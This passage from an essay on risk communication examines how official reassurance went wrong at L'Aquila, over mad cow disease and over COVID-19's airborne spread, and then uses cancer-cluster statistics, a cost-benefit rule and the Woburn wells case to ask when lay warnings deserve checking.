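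When part of a fault slips, the stress there falls, but it rises on some neighbouring rock that may already be close to breaking. One earthquake therefore makes others nearby more likely for a while, which is why aftershocks occur. The tremors that De Bernardinis cited as reassuring were a reason for more caution.

Bertolaso testified that he had repeated the idea to experts hundreds of times before the disaster and that none had corrected him. Alexander reports that even Giuliani sometimes told people the energy would disperse in small shocks. Most swarms end quietly, so someone who has lived through several could easily come to believe this.

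### The night of the earthquake

Shortly before 11 p.m. on 5 April, a magnitude 3.9 tremor shook the city. Vincenzo Vittorini, a surgeon, discussed with his wife and their frightened nine-year-old daughter whether to spend the night outside, as his father had always made the family do. He remembered the official assurances and persuaded them to stay. The main earthquake struck at 3.32 a.m. and brought down their apartment building, killing his wife and daughter. He told Hall that the old people of L'Aquila had gone outside that night, while those who were used to "the Internet, television, science" had stayed in.

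Maurizio Cora, a lawyer who lost his wife and two daughters, gave prosecutors a similar account. Alexander writes that in one satellite town, people came outside after a later tremor and civil protection workers went round telling them to calm down and go home. He still considers the link between the public statements and the deaths hard to prove. The witnesses were grieving and speaking in hindsight, and nobody knows how many of the dead would have gone outside if officials had kept quiet.

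Reports give the earthquake's magnitude as 6.3 or 5.8, and both are correct, on different scales. The judgment of the first trial, Tribunale di L'Aquila (2012), lists a moment magnitude of 6.3 and a local magnitude of 5.8. Local magnitude, the scale Charles Richter devised, depends on the height of the waves on a standard seismograph, corrected for distance. Seismologists calculate moment magnitude from the area of fault that slipped, how far it slipped and the stiffness of the rock. Large earthquakes often have a lower local magnitude because the older method largely misses the strong slow waves they produce. Physics World's *Scientists face trial over L'Aquila quake* (2010) used the lower figure, and most later accounts use the higher one.

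### The trials

Prosecutors indicted De Bernardinis and the six scientists in June 2010. They accused the seven of assessing the risk superficially and giving the public "incomplete, imprecise and contradictory information". More than 5,000 researchers signed a letter of protest, and many mistakenly believed that Italy was prosecuting seismologists for failing to predict an earthquake.

In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. He reasoned that because the scientists knew the meeting had a public purpose, they should have considered how weak the city's buildings were and corrected anything misleading that the department told the public.

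The appeal court acquitted the six scientists in November 2014. It found that the meeting had lacked a quorum, that nobody had proved the scientists knew of a planned public statement, and that their analysis of the swarm was scientifically correct. It held that only the department was responsible for informing the public. The court upheld De Bernardinis's conviction but cut his sentence to two years, which Blitz Quotidiano reports was suspended. Italy's highest court, the Court of Cassation, confirmed the appeal court's judgment in November 2015. Cavallo (2016) explains in *Qualche considerazione sulla sentenza di Appello* that even in De Bernardinis's case, the judges accepted for only some of the victims that his words had contributed to their deaths.

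Bertolaso went to trial later because his call to Stati became public only in 2012. Physics Today's *Italian official who managed earthquake risk study to stand trial* (2015) reported the order sending him to trial for manslaughter, and a court in L'Aquila acquitted him in 2016. Il Sussidiario's *Sentenza choc terremoto L'Aquila* reported that, in a civil case, an appeal court cleared the prime minister's office of responsibility for the deaths of seven students and let stand a finding that the students had behaved incautiously.

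The acquittals do not show that the scientists gave good advice. Imperiale and Vanclay point out that Italian rules did not define a proper risk assessment, so the judges had no standard for convicting someone over a poor one.

### Unlikely, and a hundred times likelier than usual

Jordan argues that Giuliani's predictions distracted the authorities and trapped them into giving a yes-or-no answer about whether a larger earthquake would hit, which nobody could know for sure. Officials tried to calm people with statements that the public took as a categorical promise that no large earthquake was coming, which Jordan calls an "anti-alarm". They did not stress that the danger had risen or tell people how to prepare. Joffe and colleagues worried about the same effect when scientists discredit a maverick in public.

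A yes-or-no answer can't convey that a small chance has grown. Suppose that a city has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a destructive earthquake on an ordinary day, and that a swarm of small earthquakes raises this a hundredfold, to 1 in 1,000. An official could truthfully say that there will probably be no destructive earthquake tomorrow, or that one is a hundred times more likely than usual, but it would be false to say that the situation is normal or that there is no danger. If the swarm continued at that level for a week, the chance for the week would be about 0.7%, compared with the usual 0.007%.

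These round numbers are invented, but close to what experts estimated for L'Aquila. Jordan told Physics World that the chance of a major earthquake in the week beginning 31 March was no more than about 1%. Grandori and Guagenti estimated that after a shock like that of 30 March, the chance was about 2%, over 100 times the usual level. They took their figure from other Italian earthquake zones and assumed that L'Aquila was similar.

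Whether such a risk justifies action depends on how disruptive the action is. At 0.7%, evacuating a city of 70,000 people for a week would be unnecessary more than 99 times out of 100. But a family can sleep in the car for a night with little trouble. Suppose a destructive earthquake would kill one in ten people living in old, cracked houses. For someone in such a house, the swarm raises the risk of dying that day from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. Many people would accept an uncomfortable night to avoid that risk.

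Officials could also have acted without ordering anyone to leave. Grandori and Guagenti suggest that officials could have calmly explained the temporary increase in risk, chosen assembly points, prepared to evacuate the hospitals and advised people to leave damaged houses. Because residents were already anxious and losing sleep, a false alarm would have done almost no additional harm. The two engineers accept that not issuing an alert was a legitimate choice, but they cannot explain why officials discouraged people from taking their own precautions.

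Disproving Giuliani's claims did not change any of these probabilities, which were based on the tremors and not on radon. But if radon had been a real warning sign, it would have mattered a great deal. Grandori and Guagenti calculate that two independent warning signs, each followed by a strong earthquake only 2% of the time, would together imply a 62.5% chance of one, so officials had good reason to check Giuliani's measurements.

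### Was Giuliani really the cause?

Jordan's diagnosis fits the meeting well. The participants spent much of their hour on whether anyone could predict earthquakes, and said little about the city's buildings. They didn't discuss a survey Barberi had compiled in 1999, which, according to the prosecution, listed more than 550 masonry buildings in L'Aquila at medium to high risk of collapse. They also didn't discuss a 1995 paper, co-written by Boschi, that ranked the L'Aquila area first of twenty Italian regions for the probability of a strong earthquake in the next two decades.

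The diagnosis fits the television interview less well. De Bernardinis gave viewers an all-clear, so they were not misreading a refutation of Giuliani. He supported the all-clear with a physical theory that would have been wrong even if Giuliani had never built a detector.

Imperiale and Vanclay blame political direction and call the meeting a stunt, and they have strong evidence. Bertolaso chose the message before any experts arrived, and the trial established that Barberi and Dolce each phoned him that evening to say the meeting "went as instructed". Boschi told Hall that the meeting's purpose had been to calm the population, though he said the scientists realised this only later. Jordan quotes Bertolaso's call but still describes the authorities as "snookered", which makes them sound more passive than they were.

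Giuliani still mattered despite the political direction. Bertolaso testified that he called the meeting because of Giuliani's predictions and the regional office's press release. The best explanation is that Giuliani's forecasts made prediction the subject of the argument, and that Bertolaso used the scientists' authority to settle it with a promise none of them had made at the meeting.

Others blame confusion over roles, but they draw opposite lessons from it. Jordan wants scientists to provide information about hazards and leave decisions to officials. Pietrucci and Ceccarelli reply that the scientists probably kept quiet because they thought their job ended with the analysis. *When Boundary Organisations Fail* (Brandmayr, 2020) describes the conflicting demands that experts in such bodies face as scientists and as public officials. When their advice precedes a disaster, they deny responsibility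 by distancing themselves from policymaking, and victims dispute this. Brandmayr separates arguments about what science is from arguments about whether a particular thing counts as science. Much of the L'Aquila dispute was of the second kind, because people disagreed over whether the court was trying science or bad risk management. Alexander, who knows all seven defendants, concludes that the court tried them as responsible public officials.

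The higher courts made the scientists responsible for the analysis and the department responsible for informing the public. This was a reasonable way to decide guilt, but it did not assign anyone to check that the public statement matched the analysis. Clearer roles would have helped at L'Aquila only if someone had also been responsible for that check. De Bernardinis fits MacKenzie's certainty trough because he relied on seismological research without doing any himself and was more certain than the seismologists.

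The remaining explanation is poor communication. A commentary published by LSE (2012) describes the case as a trial of public communication in which scientists took part, possibly without fully realising it. The commission did not issue a formal statement after the meeting, so the public had only the press conference and the interviews. Demichelis and Ongaro add that people tend to exaggerate small probabilities but ignore very small ones. That is a serious problem for relying on published numbers, because some people would hear "1 in 1,000" as "never". This tendency cannot explain what happened in L'Aquila, though, because officials there gave no number. Warner Marzocchi of the national geophysics institute said that he and his colleagues had begun testing a model that could produce a probability, but did not yet trust it enough to make a forecast.

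### New Madrid and Garfagnana

Rebutting an amateur does not always produce an all-clear. In 1990 Iben Browning, an American business consultant who studied climate, predicted a 50% chance of a large earthquake around 3 December in the New Madrid zone of the central United States, where huge earthquakes had struck in 1811 and 1812. He argued that the combined tidal pull of the Sun and Moon would peak then. Experts working for a federal advisory council reported in October that the prediction had no scientific basis, but many people still believed Browning. Schools closed and television crews gathered in the town of New Madrid, but the predicted earthquake did not happen.

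An event with a 50% chance fails to happen half the time, so the quiet day was weaker evidence against Browning than the experts' criticism of his method. The case also differs from L'Aquila in two important ways. New Madrid had not had months of increasing tremors, so rejecting the prediction left people with roughly the ordinary risk. Seismologists also kept urging people in the region to prepare for earthquakes in the long term, and did not promise that none would happen.

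Events in the Garfagnana, a valley in northern Tuscany, show how hard it is to judge an alert by its outcome. In September 1920, a shock there led many people to sleep outdoors. A magnitude-6.4 earthquake struck the next day, and Grandori and Guagenti cite a study that credits sleeping outdoors with keeping the death toll low. In January 1985, the authorities issued an alert after a magnitude-4.2 shock, but no larger earthquake followed. Giuseppe Zamberletti, the head of civil protection, faced an investigation for causing panic. By 2009 he was president of the Major Risks Commission, but he did not attend the meeting in L'Aquila.

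In January 2013, three months after Judge Billi's verdict, a magnitude 4.8 shock struck the valley. Six days later, national officials passed on a warning that more shocks were possible, and mayors told people to leave their homes for the night. Thousands did, and no strong earthquake came. Critics said officials had overreacted because they feared prosecution, and the critics may have been right about the motive. But if Grandori and Guagenti's figure applies, even a well-judged alert after such a shock would be a false alarm about 98 times in 100. A better criticism is that the warning changed on its way to residents, from a statement that more shocks were possible to an instruction to spend a winter night outdoors.

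Officials sometimes reacted to the verdict differently. Within days of the verdict, they had to deal with an earthquake emergency in the Pollino mountains of southern Italy. Alexander, who had criticised what officials said in L'Aquila, called the information they gave the public during the Pollino emergency "absolutely exemplary".

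## How "no evidence of harm" turns into "no harm"

At L'Aquila, officials promised safety after rejecting an amateur's prediction. More often, researchers look for harm and find none, and an official then tells the public that there is none. British ministers did this with mad cow disease from 1989, and the World Health Organization (WHO) did it with the airborne spread of COVID-19 in March 2020, though both dangers were real.

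### How much a negative result can prove

Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that a hazard is real. They test for it and find nothing, using a test that detects a real hazard half the time and never gives a false positive. Out of 1,000 such suspected hazards, 100 would be real, and the test would catch 50 of them. The other 950 would come back clear, including 50 real ones. So after a clear result, the chance that the hazard is real is 50 in 950, or about 5%.

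More generally, let *p* be the probability before the test and *s* the test's sensitivity, meaning the chance that it detects a hazard that is really there. If the test never gives a false positive, Bayes' rule gives:

remaining probability = *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*)

With a starting probability of 10%, the results are:

| Sensitivity of the test | Probability left after a negative result |
|---|---|
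| 0% | 10% |
| 10% | 9.1% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 1.1% |
| 99% | 0.1% |

A test that could not have found a hazard does not change the probability that the hazard exists, however many times it is run. Repeating a better test helps if the repeats fail independently. If five independent tests with 50% sensitivity all found nothing, a 10% probability would fall to about 0.3%, but five tests with the same blind spot would provide little more evidence than one.

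Rare harms are especially easy to miss. If researchers follow 1,000 people and none falls ill, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by a statistical rule of thumb for 95% confidence. At that rate, about 171,000 people would fall ill in a country of 57 million.

When an official says "there is no evidence of harm", listeners cannot tell whether researchers searched thoroughly, searched badly, or never searched at all. The statisticians Douglas Altman and Martin Bland (1995) warned doctors about this in a short article, *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*. Taken literally, the title is slightly too strong, because a clear negative result from a sensitive test is good evidence of absence.

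### Southwood's "remote" risk

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, destroys the brains of cattle. British vets identified it in 1986, and investigators soon concluded that cattle were catching it from feed containing the remains of other animals. The government banned such feed in July 1988. It had already asked a working party under Sir Richard Southwood, an Oxford zoologist, to examine the risks to animals and people.

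In its report, delivered on 9 February 1989, Southwood's group judged that the risk to humans "appears remote" and that BSE was "most unlikely" to have any implications for human health. The group added that if this judgement was wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

One of the group's two main reasons for optimism was that nobody was known to have caught BSE. But related human diseases can take years or decades to produce symptoms, and the first deaths from the human form of BSE came in 1995. A count of human cases in 1989 therefore had almost no chance of finding any.

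The other reason was scrapie, a similar disease of sheep. People in Britain had lived with scrapie for about two centuries without any sign that it harmed them. If BSE was scrapie in a new host, this was good evidence that BSE was harmless to people, but nobody knew whether it was scrapie. In May 1990 vets reported a similar disease in a pet cat. Scrapie had never been known to infect cats, so the comparison with sheep became much less reassuring.

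Officials also could not measure the risk. According to a history of the affair published by the European Environment Agency, no test could reliably detect the infection in live cattle before they showed symptoms. Nobody knew which tissues were free of it, or whether a small enough dose would be safe.

Hansard (1989), the official record of Parliament, shows ministers using this thin evidence while they still held the report. The table traces the wording from those statements to the assurances of 1990.

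| When | Who | Statement | What it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 February 1989 | Donald Thompson, junior agriculture minister | "There is no evidence that the disease can be transmitted to humans." | That it was too early for human cases to appear |
| Late February 1989 | Southwood's working party, in its published report | The risk appears remote, but would be extremely serious if the group was wrong. | |
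| 4 April 1989 | Thompson | Southwood concludes that BSE is most unlikely to have implications for human health. | The caveat |
| 13 June 1989 | John MacGregor, agriculture minister | Southwood regarded the risk as remote, and the government is acting out of "extreme prudence". | The caveat, which was the reason for prudence |
| May 1990 | Sir Donald Acheson, chief medical officer | Everyone can eat British beef safely. | Any mention of risk |

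Thompson's first statement was true. His answer in April was worse. An MP had asked him about cattle that were incubating BSE but not yet ill, and according to Hansard he replied with Southwood's general conclusion, which did not address the question. Those cattle were the main problem, because farmers were sending them to slaughter without knowing they were infected.

In June, MacGregor announced a good measure, a ban on the use of brain, spinal cord and certain other cattle organs in human food, which went further than Southwood had recommended. But Hansard shows that he introduced the government's precautions as a response to a risk that experts thought remote. The official inquiry later found that ministers had underplayed the ban's importance for public health. Slaughterhouse workers had little reason to take great care over a precaution that seemed unnecessary, and in 1995 inspectors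 found pieces of spinal cord still attached to carcasses that had already received a health stamp.

On 20 March 1996, Britain's health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten young people had developed a new variant of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (vCJD), a fatal brain disease, probably from exposure to BSE (mad cow disease). Lord Phillips's BSE Inquiry opened its report in 2000 by recalling that the government had spent ten years telling people beef was safe.

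### Richard Lacey's warnings

The best-known critic of these assurances was Richard Lacey, a professor of microbiology at Leeds and a consultant to the National Health Service. He had sat on an agriculture ministry committee until he resigned in 1989, so he was much less of an outsider than Giuliani at L'Aquila. Hodges (1996) reports in *Uncowed bearer of bad news* that in 1990 Lacey advised people under 50 not to eat British beef and called for the slaughter of six million cattle. He also said that BSE could wipe out a generation if his worst fears came true.

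Politicians responded by attacking Lacey himself. The chairman of the Commons agriculture committee said Lacey was "losing touch completely with the real world". *Bse In Humans*, a motion by the MP Robert Adley (1990) with eight signatures, called on the Department of Health to investigate Lacey's mental state. Two days later, another MP complained in the Commons of "irresponsible statements" about BSE "without any proof or evidence". In the same question, he offered no evidence himself when he invited the agriculture minister to agree that British beef was "better and healthier than ever" (Hansard, 1990).

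Scientists objected that Lacey had done no research of his own on BSE. He admitted this and told Hodges that he did not want to inject and kill animals. But Hodges notes that the ministry had a monopoly on infected carcasses, so an outsider could not have done such research without the ministry's help.

Lacey was right that BSE could infect people and that the danger was serious. By his own account, he had predicted in 1990 or 1991 that the first human cases would come in 1996, which was very close. His forecasts of the number of cases were less accurate. *Mad about bad food*, a 1996 profile in The Independent, quotes his earlier forecast of 1,500 to 9,000 cases a year and his new one of a peak of 50,000 a year and half a million in total over 20 years. He once spoke of "5 million" deaths.

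*Creutzfeldt-Jakob Disease in the UK (By Calendar Year)* (2025), the official count kept by the national surveillance unit in Edinburgh (NCJDRSU), lists 178 deaths from vCJD, with a peak of 28 in 2000 and none after 2016. Lacey's forecast of half a million was about 2,800 times that total, and even the bottom of his 1991 range was more than 50 times the 2000 peak.

Precautions that Lacey helped bring about may explain some of the gap, but not much, because most of the dangerous exposure had already happened by 1996 and his forecast that year was mainly about people already infected. Later surveys of stored appendixes found abnormal prion protein, a possible sign of infection, in about 1 in 2,000 samples. If those results reflect BSE, many more people were infected than fell ill, and Lacey's error was larger for deaths than for infections.

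He also defended his position after the evidence went against it. He had argued that BSE was probably endemic in British cattle, meaning it would persist without infected feed. In 1998 he told the Inquiry that the epidemic was fading only because farmers were burying sick cattle "on a massive scale". FWi's *MLC says Laceys evidence is unscientific* (1998) carried a reply from the meat industry's commission, which had an obvious interest but the better argument. Reported cases had fallen from more than 36,000 in 1992 to fewer than 4,000 in 1997, as expected after a ban on the feed that spread the disease.

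Lacey was sometimes more careful. In April 1996 he told Hodges to expect "hundreds, if not thousands" of human cases, and "hundreds" was about right. Two years later he wrote in Times Higher Education's *Science has failed to deliver the facts* that any figure was "nothing more than a guess", which fairly described what anyone knew. The epidemiologist Simon Cousens and colleagues calculated in *Predicting the CJD epidemic in humans* (1997) that the total could be anywhere from 75 to 80,000, depending mostly on how long the disease took to appear. That range included the right answer but was too wide to be of much use to a newspaper.

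In The Independent's profile, Southwood argued that Lacey was too pessimistic because only two more cases had arisen since March. He was right that Lacey had exaggerated, but he made the opposite mistake. A few months with few new cases were weak evidence about a disease that can take a decade or more to appear, and annual deaths kept rising until 2000.

### Why ministers said beef was safe

The wish to discredit Lacey cannot have been the main cause. Thompson was already telling Parliament that there was "no evidence" in February 1989, more than a year before the Sunday Times put Lacey's call for a mass slaughter on its front page. The assurances did become stronger in May 1990, when John Gummer, who had replaced MacGregor as agriculture minister, fed a burger to his four-year-old daughter in front of the press. But the news about the cat came out that same month and would have alarmed people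 even without Lacey.

The BSE Inquiry found that the government did not lie. Ministers and officials believed the risk was remote, so they were preoccupied with preventing what the Inquiry called "an alarmist over-reaction". To people who think a danger is almost certainly imaginary, public fear looks like the bigger problem, and a caveat that might feed it looks irresponsible. Under these conditions, "no evidence of harm" can become "no harm" without anyone inventing anything, as each speaker leaves out the least reassuring part of what the last one said.

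Commercial interests also mattered. The agriculture ministry was responsible for both food safety and farmers' prosperity. Southwood, in *'Too secret...too late'*, later judged that the ministry had been too inclined to take a "soft" line with industry, and he complained of an "over-optimistic interpretation of scientific advice". The Inquiry's explanation and Southwood's are compatible, because people who would lose by a warning find it easier to believe that the danger is remote.

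Lacey probably affected the tone of the ministers' response more than its content. His forecasts were so extreme that ministers could answer the claim that a generation might die and ignore the more modest claim that some people might. He also caused the kind of public alarm that officials feared, so their wish to calm people in 1990 is hard to separate from their wish to defeat a critic.

The reassurance did not even protect the beef trade. Within a week of Dorrell's announcement, the European Union banned exports of British beef.

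### "FACT: COVID-19 is NOT airborne"

On 28 March 2020, WHO posted on Twitter: "FACT: #COVID19 is NOT airborne." An attached image labelled the opposite claim misinformation.

Infection specialists traditionally divided diseases that spread through coughs and breath into two groups. Droplet diseases spread in blobs of fluid that fall to the ground within a metre or two. Airborne diseases, such as measles, spread in aerosols, which are particles fine enough to float around a room. People need to keep their distance and wash their hands to protect themselves from droplets. Protection from aerosols also requires ventilation, and hospital staff need close-fitting respirators instead of ordinary surgical masks.

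WHO had set out its evidence the day before in a scientific brief, *Modes of transmission of virus causing COVID-19* (2020). WHO cited an analysis of 75,465 cases in China that had not reported airborne transmission. It concluded that the virus spread primarily through droplets and contact, but that airborne spread might be possible during certain hospital procedures, such as putting a tube into a patient's windpipe. The next day, WHO went from saying that airborne transmission was "not reported" to saying that the virus was "NOT" airborne, and it left out the hospital exception.

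The large number of Chinese cases is little help in judging the method's sensitivity. Investigators traced people who had been close to a patient and found many infections among them. Droplets would produce that pattern, but so would aerosols, which, like cigarette smoke, are most concentrated near the person breathing them out. The evidence is about equally likely under either explanation, so it should not change anyone's estimate by much.

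Other outbreaks were more informative. On 10 March 2020, a choir in Washington State rehearsed indoors for two and a half hours with one member who had symptoms. Of the other 60 singers, 52 became confirmed or probable cases. The virus could have reached that many people in one evening through shared air, but hardly through droplets or shared surfaces.

In early April, Lidia Morawska, a physicist in Brisbane who had long advised WHO on air pollution, led a group of 36 specialists who took such concerns to the organisation. Apoorva Mandavilli (2020) reported in the New York Times article *239 Experts With One Big Claim* that some participants said a few firm supporters of handwashing dominated the meeting, and that WHO's advice did not change.

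In July 2020, Morawska and the physician Donald Milton then published *It Is Time to Address Airborne Transmission of Coronavirus Disease 2019*, with the support of 239 scientists. They accepted that the evidence for airborne spread was incomplete. But they argued that the evidence for spread by large droplets and contaminated surfaces was incomplete too, and that WHO had not waited for proof before telling people to wash their hands. They asked for better ventilation, air filters and less crowding in public buildings.

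WHO changed its wording in stages:

- **July 2020:** a new brief stated that short-range aerosol transmission in crowded, badly ventilated rooms "cannot be ruled out".
- **April 2021:** a page of public advice explained that people can catch the virus by inhaling aerosols, including at distances of more than a metre.
- **December 2021:** the same page used the word "airborne" for this kind of spread.
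- **April 2024:** WHO published new terms that drop the division between droplets and aerosols and refer to "infectious respiratory particles" of all sizes.

The July wording was better than "NOT", but it was a poor guide to action. Experts can rule out very little, so "cannot be ruled out" applies to a danger that is 1% likely as well as to one that is 90% likely.

### The five-micron mistake

Much of the dispute came from a rule about particle size. WHO's March 2020 brief classed particles larger than 5 to 10 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) as droplets and smaller ones as the kind that stay in the air, a division that aerosol scientists knew was wrong.

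In still air, a small particle falls at a speed proportional to the square of its diameter. A 5-micron water particle falls at about 0.75 millimetres per second and takes roughly half an hour to drop 1.5 metres. A 100-micron particle is 20 times as wide and falls about 400 times as fast, so it reaches the floor in around five seconds. Particles of 10 or 20 microns, which WHO counted as droplets, can therefore stay up for minutes in still air, and longer in a draught.

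Katherine Randall, a doctoral student at Virginia Tech, worked with the aerosol scientist Linsey Marr and others to trace the rule back through decades of medical papers. *How did we get here* (Randall, Ewing and colleagues, 2021) reports that the engineer William Wells put the dividing line near 100 microns in the 1930s. The 5-micron figure came from research on tuberculosis, whose bacteria cause infection only if they get deep into the lungs, where larger particles seldom reach. Later writers seem to have confused the size that reaches the deep lung with the size that stays in the air, and textbooks repeated the error.

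Using this rule, a hospital specialist could reason that the virus probably travelled mostly in particles larger than 5 microns, that these fall quickly, and that COVID-19 was therefore not airborne. The reasoning was valid, but it relied on a false premise about how quickly the particles fall. A physicist who had never treated a patient was better placed to notice this error than most doctors.

In a serious reply to Morawska and Milton, Zain Chagla and other infection specialists pointed out that each COVID-19 patient infected only two or three others on average, far fewer than a measles patient does. That counts against the virus spreading as easily as measles, but it does not show how the virus travels, since tuberculosis is also airborne and usually spreads slowly.

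Another objection was that researchers had rarely grown live virus from samples of room air. *Ten scientific reasons in support of airborne transmission of SARS-CoV-2* (Trisha Greenhalgh, Jimenez and colleagues, 2021) answered that sampling equipment often damages the virus, and that nobody had ever grown measles or tuberculosis from room air, although both are airborne. The rarity of live virus in these samples was therefore weak evidence against airborne transmission.

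### Error, shortages and rivalry at WHO

WHO's denial was a reply to rumours, not to Morawska's group, which met with the organisation later. WHO was campaigning against what it called an "infodemic" of false information, and the format of its post required a verdict of true or false. That probably explains the capital letters and the missing exception for hospitals. It doesn't explain why WHO's specialists had already concluded in the technical brief that the virus spread by droplets.

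A more cynical explanation is that protective equipment was scarce. On 3 March 2020 WHO warned that health workers were running out of it, and estimated that the world needed 89 million medical masks a month. If WHO had declared the virus airborne, hospitals everywhere would have wanted respirators that did not exist. This may well have made the droplet theory more attractive, but the evidence is circumstantial. The shortage also doesn't explain why WHO was slow to stress ventilation, which requires no masks, or why it avoided the word "airborne" until the end of 2021, when supplies had recovered.

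Honest error explains more. *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission during the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Jimenez, Marr and colleagues, 2022) traces the error to Charles Chapin, an American health official who argued in 1910 that most infections pass by close contact. Chapin was fighting the old belief that disease came from foul air, and he worried that people who feared the air would not bother to wash their hands. For the rest of the century, his successors treated infection at close range as a sign that droplets had spread the disease. Several of these historians were also leading critics of WHO and so were writing about a dispute they had taken part in, but anyone can check the error in the size rule because it is a matter of physics.

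Rivalry between fields helps explain why the error lasted. By July 2020, people with long experience of how particles move had presented the physics to WHO's advisers. But the advisers gave more weight to the kind of evidence their own field produced, as did the government scientists who discounted the Cumbrian sheep farmers. Soumya Swaminathan, WHO's chief scientist during the pandemic, told the journal Science in 2022 that she regretted that WHO had not called the virus airborne much earlier.

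## How often lay warnings are right, and how their authors get a hearing

People still write about Richard Lacey and Lidia Morawska largely because they were right about the main danger. People seldom write books about warnings that come to nothing, so a reader who knows only the famous cases will overestimate the chance that the next outsider is right. A better estimate needs a count that includes the failures. American health departments can supply one, because residents regularly ask them whether a town has too much cancer.

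### 428 suspected cancer clusters

A cancer cluster is more cancer cases than expected among a group of people in one area over a set period. For *Cancer clusters in the USA* (2012), Goodman, Naiman and colleagues collected every public report they could find of a state or federal investigation that began with a community's suspicion between 1990 and 2011.

| What they counted | Number |
|---|---|
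| Investigations, in 38 states | 428 |
| Cancer types or groups of types that worried residents | 567 |
| Types with a confirmed excess | 72 (13%) |
| Investigations that linked the excess to a suspected exposure | 3 |
| Investigations that found a clear cause | 1 |

The clear cause was work at a shipyard. Around Charleston, South Carolina, cancer of the lining of the lungs was about four times as common as expected from statewide rates, and 12 of the 19 patients had worked at the naval shipyard. Doctors already knew that asbestos caused this cancer in shipyard workers, so the investigation explained the cluster but did not add to knowledge of the disease.

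Other tallies are even lower. According to The Gazette's *Iowa is changing the way it looks for cancer clusters* (2024), the state's cancer registry has investigated 150 suspected clusters since 1994 and confirmed one, a group of brain tumours whose cause nobody found. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) investigated 108 clusters between 1961 and 1982 and found no clear cause for any.

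The 13% figure comes from investigation reports and is not the share of all worried residents who are right. American health agencies may receive 1,000 to 2,000 inquiries a year about disease clusters and settle most in a phone call, so the reports probably cover the more plausible suspicions. But Goodman and colleagues left out workplace clusters and investigations that began with a known chemical spill, where people may have had better grounds for worry. Illinois and Texas produced 60% of the investigations.

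Statistical tests can also err in both directions. Suppose a town would normally have four cases of a cancer in ten years, and pollution doubles the expected number to eight. By the usual standard, officials would need to see at least nine cases to call the excess significant, which would happen only about 41% of the time. But chance alone also produces clusters. Goodman and colleagues cite a county-by-county analysis of Minnesota's cancer records that found 1,500 statistically significant clusters.

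Residents can count the sick people they know, but they rarely know how many to expect. In 2023 a US Air Force Reserve unit on a polluted former base made a reasonable inquiry about 18 members who had developed cancer over ten years. Epidemiologists calculated that about 50 cases would have been normal, as Britt, Beam and colleagues (2026) report in *A Standardized Approach to Non-Infectious Disease Cluster Investigations*.

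The low number of known causes reflects the limits of the investigations as well as residents' mistakes. Even when an excess was real, investigators almost never explained it, and Goodman and colleagues blame the investigators' methods. Charles Lynch, who led Iowa's registry for thirty years, still defends the investigations. He told The Gazette that when officials did not respond, people felt the officials were covering something up.

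### When a warning is worth checking

A warning can be probably wrong and still worth checking. Weather forecasters face a similar choice. Palmer and Richardson (2014), in *Decisions, decisions…!*, advise people to take a precaution when the probability of bad weather, multiplied by the loss it would cause, exceeds the cost of the precaution. For warnings, the rule becomes:

investigate if *p* × *L* > *C*

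Here *p* is the probability that the warning is right, *L* is the loss that investigating would avoid if the warning is right, and *C* is the cost of investigating. *L* includes only harm that people can still prevent, and it is zero if the investigation would miss the danger.

Suppose residents believe that solvents in a town well are giving children leukaemia. Officials put the chance that they are right at 1%, slightly more than the share of Goodman's investigations that linked a cluster to an exposure. If the residents are right, closing the well would avoid $10 million worth of harm, after subtracting the cost of finding other water. Checking is therefore worth up to $100,000. If a laboratory can test the water for $1,000, officials should order the test, even though the residents are 99% likely to be wrong.

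A full epidemiological study would not be justified at that stage. Britt and colleagues estimate that one would cost $750,000 to $1.5 million, and at the higher price it would be justified only if the chance that the residents were right exceeded 15%. A bad result from the water test might raise the chance that far, so cheap checks should come first. An AI company can often check a claim about a model's answers within hours, so many claims are worth checking even if they are probably wrong.

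The Air Force uses a similar sequence. Its epidemiologists ask for a list of cases, compare the total with the expected number, and begin a full study only if several further conditions hold. Of eight consultations in 2023 and 2024, two led to a full study. The procedure saves money, but a full study generally requires at least 16 cases and a confirmed exposure to a known hazard, so a small community with a new kind of problem would struggle to qualify.

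The same arithmetic applies to public alarms, as Roulston and Smith illustrate with Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They value the villagers' wasted hour at $60 and the sheep at $600, so the boy should shout whenever he thinks a wolf is more than 10% likely, even if nine in ten of his alarms turn out false. But when false alarms make people ignore warnings, it can be better to wait for a higher probability before issuing one. Checking a warning quietly doesn't make the public ignore later ones, so officials can check many more warnings than they pass on.

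Alarmists can exploit this rule. Anyone who claims that millions will die can make *L* so large that even a one-in-a-million chance seems to justify an expensive inquiry. Officials need some reason to believe the figures besides that person's word. A record of past predictions helps. Giuliani's false alarms at L'Aquila were a reason to trust his next forecast less, though not to leave his detectors untested.

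### Woburn's wells

Woburn, Massachusetts, a former tanning and chemical town near Boston, began pumping drinking water from a new well, G, in 1964 and later added well H nearby. Residents of East Woburn complained about the taste and smell. Anne Anderson, whose son Jimmy developed leukaemia, wondered whether the water had caused it. Most people in the 1970s dismissed her as a distraught mother, Kennedy writes in *Stalking Woburn's mystery killer*, and officials who tested the wells repeatedly called the water unpleasant but safe. Routine tests at the time were mainly for bacteria, so they could not have detected industrial solvents.

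In 1979 the authorities found trichloroethylene and other solvents in both wells and closed them. Anderson and a local clergyman, Bruce Young, gathered reports of sick children and marked their homes on a map. Twelve Woburn children had developed leukaemia since 1969, and six of them lived in a six-block area that the wells supplied directly. Young asked the state health department to investigate. In 1981 it confirmed that the number of cases was unusually high but could not identify a cause.

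In *Popular epidemiology and toxic waste contamination* (1992), Phil Brown uses Woburn as his main example of what he calls popular epidemiology, in which laypeople gather evidence about a disease and enlist scientists to help explain it. The residents recruited two Harvard statisticians, Stephen Lagakos and Marvin Zelen, and more than 200 volunteers telephoned households for them. In 1986, Lagakos, Zelen and their colleague Barbara Wessen reported that children whose homes had received water from the wells had about three times the leukaemia rate of other Woburn children. They also linked the water to some birth defects.

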